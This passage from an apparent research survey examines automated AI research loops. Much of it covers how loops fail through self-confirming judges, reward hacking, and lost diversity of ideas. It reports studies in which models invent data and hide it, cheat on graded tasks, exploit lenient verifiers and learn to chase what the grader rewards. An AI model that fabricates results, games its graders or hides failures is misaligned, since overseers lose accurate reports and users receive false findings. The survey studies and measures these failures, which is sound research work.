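### When the generator is its own judge

In many loops, the generator and judge are the same model or share most of their weights, so the judge is likely to miss the mistakes the generator makes. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. The generator does not have to look for weaknesses in the judge, because their errors already match.

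Training a model by rewarding its most common answer does the most harm on questions where the model is confidently mistaken. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Ten attempts agree on a wrong answer, four are right, and two give other wrong answers. Training wrongly rewards the ten and fails to reward the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If only six attempts had agreed on the wrong answer, with four still right, ten rewards would have been wrong. When the most common answer is correct, every reward is correct.

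In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), Tan, Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in several self-rewarding methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without giving it the correct answers and tested it on six sets of competition-style problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% |
| The model's own verdict on each answer | 13.4% |
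| Share of attempts that gave the same answer | 27.1% |
| Whether the answer was the most common one | 33.0% |
| Pooled answers of two versions of the model | 37.5% |
| The correct answers | 38.9% |

Training the model on its own verdicts cut its accuracy by almost half. Rewarding the most common answer worked better, as it did for Pu and colleagues when their filter kept the questions well posed. Pooling two versions of the model, trained on different questions, worked almost as well as using the correct answers, because the versions didn't always make the same confident mistakes. In separate tests with artificial errors, Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

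The pooled method made right answers more frequent but did not make more problems solvable. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 54.8% before training and 52.8% afterwards, which fits the earlier account of sharpening. These problems also have a single correct answer, so it is easy to see when two versions of the model disagree. But two versions could easily share a mistaken view of which research idea is promising.

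A model's confidence can become a less reliable grade of its answers even when the training rewards are correct. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. Training pushes it towards doing so, and how often it gives the answer then no longer reflects the 60% chance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this overconfidence follows from rewarding whole answers as right or wrong. A system trained on problems with a verifier could therefore grade its own work poorly on problems without one.

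### Invented data and other shortcuts

There are many ways to make unfinished research look finished. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that they could finish only by misrepresenting something. The right response was to say that the task couldn't be completed honestly. In one task, the data file had nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature readings for machines that didn't exist, and recommended a maintenance schedule for them.

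Yang and colleagues found what they call an integrity problem in 34.2% of 231 runs. Outright misconduct occurred in 15.6% of runs, and another 18.6% had poor or incomplete work that they didn't count as misconduct. Claude committed misconduct in one task, GPT-5.2 in two and Kimi in twelve. No model tuned its work on the test data or reported only its favourable metrics, two offences that machine-learning courses and papers often warn against.

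Yang and colleagues repeated the three tasks with missing data three times for each model. They used two versions of the instructions, one of which forbade the model to stop or report failure.

| Instructions | Runs that used invented data | Runs that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping forbidden | 36 of 63 | 13 of 63 |
| No such rule | 35 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

The rule had almost no effect on whether models invented data, but a large effect on whether they admitted it. (Elsewhere the paper says that every model invented data in all three tasks, which these counts contradict.) Yang and colleagues blame training that rewards models for finishing tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. They also labelled the runs themselves without measuring how often two people agreed on a label, and the models they tested are several releases old.

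A language model given a checklist for each task and the full record of the run labelled fewer than 85% of runs correctly. A system that relied on such a judge would sometimes accept invented results and build on them.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking by agents in 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. The rates were much higher for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. This gap suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably make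 them cheat often.

Even the lowest rate may be too high for a loop. Gray Swan wants rates "very close to 0%" because agents get chances to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Selection makes this worse. If each of 100 attempts has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 55% chance that at least one cheats. At 4.1% per attempt, that chance is over 98%. If cheating earns the top score, the loop will keep a cheating attempt and discard the honest ones. Ordinary experiments may offer fewer chances to cheat than the test scenarios, so these figures show how selection magnifies a small rate rather than how often real loops fail.

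Measured rates can also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any one shortcut. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by changing what a model has learned about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes too.

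The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

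With the early version, the copies broke the promise 40% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. With the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

To check whether later versions were simply more responsive to documents of any kind, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader's style grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between users, company leaders and EU law, with no grader involved, the results changed much less. The trend varied between evaluations. The released o3 also had safety training that these versions lacked, so the rates don't describe it.

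One remedy is to train on a wider range of tasks so that narrow tricks stop working, but this may favour systems that seek reward, because that strategy can work in many different environments.

Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced in 100 rounds if there are ten kinds, but in only one round if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases. The post *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model and finds that enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

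But doing what the developers intended also works across tasks, so a variety of tasks doesn't by itself determine whether a system learns to do that or to seek reward. Which one it learns probably depends on how often the graders reward something the developers didn't want. If they never did, both strategies would earn the same reward, and training would not favour one over the other.

Training with bad graders can make a model misbehave when it is being graded without making it misbehave elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to grading. It also misbehaved on those tests when the researchers told it that a grader would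 score its response and made the grader visible. This is only partly reassuring for a research loop, because almost every task in it is graded.

### When more optimisation helps

The same search that finds a judge's mistakes can find ideas that people have missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including exploits and discoveries. One case is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke a convention that players learn as children, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human opening patterns by playing against itself, then replaced some of them with its own.

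The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so more optimisation could not make the score diverge from the goal. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods, which can also be checked exactly. With an imperfect judge, more optimisation can still improve the actual results up to a point, after which it makes them worse. Better grading allows more optimisation before that happens.

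Improving the grading can also help more than generating more candidates. If the loop averages nine independent judgements of each of the 100 candidates in the noisy-judge example, the noise has the same spread as true quality, and the winner is worth about 1.8 instead of 0.8. If the loop instead spent those 900 judgements on 900 candidates, with one judgement each, the winner would be worth only about 1.0. But averaging wouldn't help against the judge in the table, because it would make the same mistake nine times.

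New human verdicts can correct that kind of mistake if people see the candidates that fooled the judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh verdicts and retraining the judge at k evenly spaced stages would raise the final true score by βd log k. They assume that α and β stay the same at each stage, and they predict no improvement in the part of the error from simple noise.

Training can reduce the tendency to cheat as well. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering deception, reward hacking and other behaviour. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking, so good behaviour, like bad behaviour,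 can spread to new kinds of task.

People can use a hidden test to notice when these measures have failed. If an independent judge with equally noisy scores graded the winner from the first example, its score would average about 0.8, which would make the original 7.9 look suspicious. The test's results must not be used to choose candidates, because the loop would then start to select for the test's errors too. The test is also harder to keep hidden from agents that can search files and the web. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents that solved evaluation tasks by getting information the designers hadn't meant them to have.

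## Judges that the loop builds and revises itself

A fixed test stops being useful once every candidate does well on it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) compares a self-improving agent to a student who studies for a single exam and has no reason to learn more after acing it. In the paper's example, a loop used an unchanging AI reviewer to improve an agent that writes papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the test set, so its verdicts could no longer show which version of the agent was better.

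If the loop can change the test, the test's criteria may drift towards what the system already does well. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent that revised its own work claimed an improvement in every cycle, so a loop that relied on those claims would have accepted every change.

Chen and colleagues found that few systems rewrite their own criteria with nobody checking. The systems that come closest keep an outside reference that the loop can't change, such as a set of examples with known answers.

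### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one workspace that holds the code for several agents. For research papers, these are a writer, a reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three. The underlying language models don't change. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system archives the versions it produces so it can return to an older one.

Most steps test one version on one task and record a pass or a fail. Occasionally, the meta-agent makes a new version by editing a copy of an existing one. In most runs, the archive may grow to about the number of tests raised to the power 0.6, so 1,000 tests allow about 63 versions.

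To decide which version to edit, the search looks at how well its descendants have done. A version's own score predicts this poorly, because an edit can leave the current score unchanged and still make later edits more productive. The search therefore pools the results of a version and everything descended from it:

branch score = passes / (passes + fails)

Suppose version A passed 6 of its own 10 tests, but its descendants passed only 10 of 40. Version B passed 5 of 10, and its descendants passed 30 of 40. A's branch scores 16/50, or 0.32, and B's scores 35/50, or 0.70. B is therefore more likely to be chosen as the parent, even though A passed more of its own tests. The choice is partly random, so branches with few tests can still be chosen.

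The reviewer that grades the papers is fixed for a period called an epoch, so it holds every version of the writer in that epoch to the same standard. During the epoch, the meta-agent's edits also produce new reviewers, which the search tests on the anchor. The anchor for paper reviewing is a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions, and the anchor for proof grading is a set of proofs that people have graded.

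At the end of an epoch, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the anchor. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + passes, 1 + fails) distribution. A reviewer that got 9 of 10 examples right would score 0.64 and lose to one that got 80 of 100 right, which would score 0.73.

The search then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control run, the ranking of versions hardly changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings before and after. Regrading old work is expensive, so the search doubles the gap between possible replacements each time, which limits the total regrading to twice the number of tests. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* also reports that using a cheaper, open model for most of the paper-reviewing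 search cut its cost about 13-fold, with similar accuracy.

The anchor gives a simple guarantee. Let Q be a reviewer's true score on the anchor, and suppose each estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2η

If the system scores every reviewer on the full anchor, η is zero and each replacement must raise Q. With 100 equally weighted examples, there can be at most 100 replacements, so the rule that prevents drift also means this kind of improvement eventually stops.

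No version can change the anchor, the scoring code or the rule for replacing a reviewer. The meta-agent also never sees results on the examples used to decide which versions and reviewers to keep.

### How much the changing judge helped

Iacob and colleagues compared the writers with a writer from a similar search in which the reviewer stayed fixed. Four AI reviewers then judged 100 papers from each writer. The table shows the percentage of papers each reviewer accepted.

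| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-reviewer search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist's reviewer prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the fixed-reviewer search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

Other AI reviewers also preferred the Red Queen system's papers, so the gain doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. But no human expert read the papers, and AI reviewers tend to share errors. The writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it hadn't trained against, but it is unclear whether the papers contained better research.

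Programming gives a firmer check, because tests show whether the code works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance.

The changing judge may also have had little to do with that difference. The search found its best coder after only three of its 11 code reviewer replacements. Every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search little information. The last one accepted 21% of failing patches, but only 35% of correct ones. Any real gain more likely came from code that the coder and reviewer shared. About 83% of the accepted code edits changed shared parts or changed both agents, so work on the reviewer could have improved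 the coder directly.

In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 on 20 Olympiad problems, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, respectively. The hand-designed system also earned full marks on more proofs.

Iacob and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using cheaper models. In paper reviewing, the reviewer reached 78.2% accuracy on the anchor when the search never replaced its evaluator and 91.2% when it did. This supports replacing the reviewer, although selecting reviewers on the anchor probably inflates their scores on it. In the proof experiments, a control let the grader evolve but never used the new graders to guide the search. Its final grader agreed with human grades 65.7% of the time, almost the same as the full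 method's 67.3%. Its prover scored 3.05, compared with 3.60 for the full method, but with only 20 problems the uncertainty was more than a point either way.

The Red Queen system was also meant to correct a bias toward AI-written papers, which the anchor couldn't reveal. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted 45% of human-written papers and between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones, but its accuracy on the human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%.

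This method treats every collected paper as deserving rejection, although nobody checked whether each one did. Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The reviewer became stricter in a direction people had chosen, which is different from becoming better at recognising good research.

Errors in the anchor limit the reviewer too. Suppose 10 of 100 anchor papers have the wrong label. A perfect reviewer would score 90. A reviewer that is right about 85 of the 90 correctly labeled papers and agrees with 8 of the 10 wrong labels would score 93, so the system would promote it over the perfect one. Conference decisions, the anchor for paper reviewing, contain many such errors. The Red Queen experiments show that a judge can improve when the system uses an anchor to decide which changes to keep, but they don't test whether it could improve without one.

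### Agents that write a test from scratch

An anchored loop still needs people to supply the anchor. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could build the whole evaluator themselves. Each of nine agents had to produce at least 100 questions on coding, office work and reasoning, along with the code to grade them. Each had three hours, $100 for its own computing and $100 for trial runs.

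Zhang and colleagues then froze each evaluator and used it to score 13 models. For every pair of models, they checked whether the evaluator's ranking matched those of 14 established benchmarks. The agents had seen scores from six of these benchmarks, while the other eight stayed hidden until the end. The agents could try their questions on only four of the 13 models.

The best evaluator, built by Grok 4.7, ranked 74.9% of the pairs in the same order as the benchmarks did. An evaluator that gave every model the same score would get 50%, and the highest possible result was 91.2%, because the benchmarks disagree about some pairs. Grok's evaluator therefore achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over 50%.

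Zhang and colleagues came close with a much simpler test of 120 tasks drawn at random from public sources, which ordered 68.3% of the pairs correctly. One agent's evaluator ran out of budget before it scored every model. Of the other eight, only four beat the random sample when they scored the same models, two of them by less than a percentage point. The sample did depend on human judgement, because people chose the 16 sources, screened the tasks and decided how many to draw from each.

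Success on the visible benchmarks didn't guarantee success on the hidden ones. On a second measure, which compared scores as well as the order of the models, Claude Fable 5.1 built the best evaluator for the visible benchmarks but came fourth on the hidden ones, where Grok led.

Grok's evaluator also overfit the visible data. Grok had chosen question weights that reproduced the known results of its trial models, and as a result 6 of its 20 office-work questions carried 94% of the score for that area. Weighting all its questions equally would have raised its overall agreement with the benchmark scores from 22 to 37 out of 100, with almost no effect on the ordering. Three leading models scored 100% on the office-work questions, so this part of the test couldn't distinguish between them even when it was new.

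Running Grok's evaluator on all the models cost $8.63, compared with $109 for a test of similar length by Fable 5.1. The difference matters because a loop may use the same evaluator hundreds of times. But ranking 13 very different models is probably easier than telling whether a small edit improved one system, which is what a loop usually has to do. Each agent made only one attempt, so some of the differences between agents may be due to luck.

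The agents did not control the established benchmarks, and success was defined as agreement with them. An agent that built a better test of ability would have lost marks wherever its test disagreed with the benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that agents can approximate existing tests using fewer resources, but it can't show that they can build better ones.

### A development score that stopped tracking progress

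A-Evolve-Training, the system that ran a 30-billion-parameter model's later training for several weeks, had two scores to judge its progress by: a development score that it calculated itself and a score on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA logic-puzzle contest. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reached 0.86 on the leaderboard. The top human entry scored 0.87, and the system placed eighth among about 4,000 entries.

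In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked workspace. Seven tried different changes to the training data or method, and one reran the original recipe to show how much results varied by chance. Another agent collected the results, and a meta-agent used them to write the search plan for the next round.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
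| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The two scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the agents raised the development score on equations, the system's weakest type of puzzle, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score barely changed. When an agent gave the equation puzzles less weight, the development score for them fell, but the leaderboard score did not. The meta-agent concluded that equations no longer held the model back. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score.

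The system stopped relying on its own measure, which Shi and colleagues describe as a discovery, but people had prepared it to do so. A written "constitution" that the meta-agent couldn't edit required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the scores. The meta-agent still had to work out which changes were widening the gap and what to try instead, but without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like its greatest success.

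People had also fixed the base model, the code for data preparation, training and evaluation, and the computing cluster's setup. The system changed its search plan and how much it relied on one score, but the outside score that justified those changes stayed the same.

The leaderboard was not a completely fresh test, because the system saw its results after each round and used them to decide what to do next. With at most 32 candidates, though, the system could exploit the leaderboard much less than a search with thousands could. The gain from 0.85 to 0.86 is small, and Shi and colleagues ran the four rounds only once. The gap between 0.93 and 0.85 in round 3 is much stronger evidence that the development score had become misleading.

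### Checking a verifier that an agent wrote

When an agent picks a new problem, there may be no labelled examples or leaderboard. The Infinity Machine tries to manage without a person in this case. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes an autonomous mode in which one agent chooses an open mathematical problem, looks up the best known result and writes a verifier for new solutions. Three checks then decide whether to trust the verifier and its results:

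1. The system runs the verifier on cases with known outcomes. Valid solutions must get the stated values, and the verifier must reject invalid ones or score them no better than the starting solution.
2. Another agent looks for mistakes in the problem description and tries to build invalid solutions that the verifier accepts. The system runs every attempt itself.
3. After the search, an agent that has never seen the verifier writes its own checker and tests the best solution.

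The agents can't edit the program that enforces these checks. But the agent that writes the verifier also supplies the known cases, so if it misunderstands the problem, both may contain the same mistake.

Ganesan ran the autonomous mode three times, at $8 to $10 per run, and each run tied the existing record. In the first run, the agent had assumed that the record size for a certain error-correcting code was 215, but the auditing agent searched online and found a public solution with 223. Without this check, the system could have rediscovered a known result and reported it as new. The evaluator improved because the auditor found information from outside the system.

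In the second run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a poor solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The three checks missed the error because they tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave better solutions higher scores. If the search had found a solution with 179 comparisons, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the report.

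The Infinity Machine's successes came from an earlier set of fourteen problems, which Ganesan worked on with it for six days at a model cost of about $180. The agents improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information. For example, they found a circuit that prepares an error-protected quantum state in 6 time steps, while the published circuit with the same number of gates needed 8. They made no progress on four other problems.

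Ganesan, working with an AI coding assistant, chose these problems, wrote the verifiers and starting solutions, and updated the agents' notes between sessions. He also replaced some of the search strategies by hand, and the next sessions produced two of the better results. These successes show that agents can search well when given a good verifier, but they are little evidence of whether agents can write one.

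The verifiers that Ganesan wrote had weaknesses too. Agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within a single round, by finding things that the rules failed to count or rewarded too generously. In two cases, the agents described the weakness in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Of the 104 recorded attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but in 8 of those, some or all of the gain came from scoring rules that Ganesan later fixed.

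The system was also supposed to improve its own prompts and tools. It wrote four pieces of advice for itself, which raised its score on practice tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but doubled the cost. The fixed program rejected them because the cost was over its limit. All the discoveries therefore came from the original version of the system.

### Improving an evaluator without outside labels

*Verify by Doing* (2026) comes closer to a judge that improves without an anchor, because its agent and evaluator develop together with no external feedback on their results. The evaluator can inspect the outcome of the agent's actions, and it revises its own instructions and grading criteria. On the AutomationBench benchmark, freezing those instructions and criteria lowered the average score by 1.6 percentage points, and removing the new inspections lowered it by 2.7 points.

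An evaluator can therefore improve somewhat by revising its own criteria, even if no one supplies the right verdicts. But the loop was still grounded, because the task requirements stayed fixed and the inspections brought in facts from outside the model. The inspections also mattered more than the revisions. For many research questions, there is less to inspect because working out the requirements is part of the research.

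*VeriEvolve* (2026) has agents build an evaluator and freeze it before improving anything else. An external verifier then measures how often the evaluator is right, but the agents never see the verifier's verdicts. However, the second stage of the experiment included only tasks on which the evaluator and the verifier had agreed at least 85% of the time. A loop without the external verifier would lack this check on which evaluators are good enough to use.

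A judge could also separate candidates perfectly but rank them in the wrong order. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) therefore trains the judge both to tell answers apart and to agree with an anchor about which are better. Its proof that this improves the judge assumes that agreement with the anchor limits the judge's remaining errors. That assumption is reasonable for answers that resemble the anchor's examples, but less certain for new kinds of work.

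Even an anchor that isn't used in training can show whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If the average score of a loop's papers rises from 5 to 6 and the labelled items also gain a point, the judge has probably become more lenient. If the labelled items' scores stay the same, the papers may have improved. The labelled items need to resemble the new work, though, because a judge could still grade familiar papers correctly while overrating an idea that none of them contains.

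## Loss of variety in ideas, tasks and methods

A research loop can also stall because its candidates become too alike, even if its judge is accurate. Unlike model collapse, this can happen while every idea is sound and every program passes its tests. Scoring outputs one at a time can't reveal the loss of variety, and the average score may rise as variety falls.

### Counting different ideas

A plain count of distinct ideas gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one. The effective number of ideas corrects for this by taking the exponential of the entropy:

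N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of outputs that use approach i. Ten equally common approaches give an N of 10. If one approach accounts for 91% of outputs and nine others for 1% each, N is about 1.6.

The formula doesn't specify when two ideas count as the same. A related measure, the Vendi score, compares ideas using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Two near-duplicates then count as little more than one idea.

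### Training that rewards the likeliest success

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model actually gives, so it favours methods the model already uses often. Suppose a model solves a problem with method A in 30% of attempts and with method B in 10%. Both always work, and the other 60% of attempts fail. In its simplest form, training changes the logarithm of each method's weight in proportion to

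p(r − r̄)

where p is how often the model uses the method, r is the method's reward and r̄ is the average reward. With a reward of 1 for success, r̄ is 0.4. Method A gets a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and method B gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so A pulls further ahead although B is just as good.

Faster learning can worsen the loss of variety. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, compared training methods on a smaller model. Among three related methods, those that raised the reward fastest were also the most prone to a collapse in entropy. A penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model prevented this collapse.

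The same thing happens with research ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model proposed changes to a program that trains a small language model. Another system coded and ran each experiment, and the result served as the model's reward. Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the highest reward in each round did not improve.

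In the first round, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard normalisation step with another or averaging recent versions of the model. By the last round, this had risen to 119 of 128. If the two changes were equally common and all the other ideas were different from each other, the effective number of ideas fell from about 35 to about 3.

The reward explains much of this. Ideas earned nothing if their code failed to run, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complex. The model therefore did well by proposing ideas that were easy to build. This is a sensible way to raise the average reward, but researchers would usually prefer one excellent idea to a hundred safe ones. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas and saw no clear gain, though they stopped those runs early.

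### Whether training reduces what a model can solve

Researchers measure this kind of narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

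Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

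Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest school-level problems. The starting model and the trained model had each solved 25 of them. The starting model had at least one valid argument for 24, and the trained model for 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

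ProRL (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with longer, carefully controlled training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two conclusions by describing shrinkage and expansion as two stages of the same process.

In a later reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what the fall means. They note that training usually samples only about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already so close to 1 that more training on that problem can't improve it. The extra training can still make the model's answers less varied. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data, its pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3%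 to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found gains that the totals had hidden. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

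A model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed 256 times. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, all 256 attempts fail 77% of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore be old ones that were too rare to show up, and no practical number of samples would fully settle which abilities are new.

The most common training method has particular trouble with such problems because it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this with three rounds of training, each of which showed the model about 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over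 the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

The worked solutions came from a teacher, so this remedy is a form of grounding, and a small amount of it had a large effect. The dispute leaves little doubt that ordinary training narrows the range of a model's solutions, but a loop may be able to avoid this by concentrating on problems it cannot yet solve or by getting occasional outside help.

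### How often research ideas repeat

In the best-known early measurement, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), whose test of AI judges is described above, generated 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found only about 200 that were not duplicates. Some ideas are much rarer than others, so more sampling keeps finding a few new ones, but they take more and more samples to find. If all ideas were equally likely, finding only 200 in 4,000 samples would mean that practically none were left to find.

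*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest recent measurement of variety in AI-generated research ideas. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas with five models and five prompting methods, including the AI Scientist's. Each idea started from five papers in one of 155 research areas. They used embeddings to measure the average distance between ideas in each area, then compared the ideas with the human papers used as starting points.

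| Source of the ideas | Average distance between ideas in the same area |
|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 |
| AI, all ideas | 0.554 |
| AI, pairs from different prompting methods | 0.572 |
| AI, pairs from different models | 0.570 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. This pattern held in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, whose ideas had a spread of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching papers. Although the prompts asked for novelty, the AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work citing those papers did (a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410).

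A gap of 7.5% is much less striking than 200 ideas out of 4,000, partly because the studies measure different things. Si, Yang and Hashimoto drew many ideas on the same topic, while Tang and Yang kept changing the starting papers, which forces some variety. The true gap could also be smaller than 7.5%, because embeddings reflect wording as well as content, and a model tends to write up all its ideas in a similar style.

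Running many copies of one model adds little variety, because each copy has the same tendencies. Using several models helps only partly. In Tang and Yang's figures, pairs of ideas from different models close about a third of the gap between AI and human variety. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they share some tendencies. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists a bias toward training-data defaults among the six recurring failures in four attempts at autonomous research.

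Variety seems to matter for results as well as for its own sake. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss et al., 2025) found that agents with more varied initial ideas did better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. A controlled experiment that changed the variety of ideas also suggested that variety helps, which makes it less likely that the link arises only because better models have both more varied ideas and higher scores.

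### Task generators that settle on a narrow band

A self-play loop also has to keep producing useful problems. Pu and colleagues' stable loop stalled when its proposer nearly stopped producing new problems of the right difficulty. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in R-Zero, where the proposer gets the highest reward for problems that split the solver's answers evenly.

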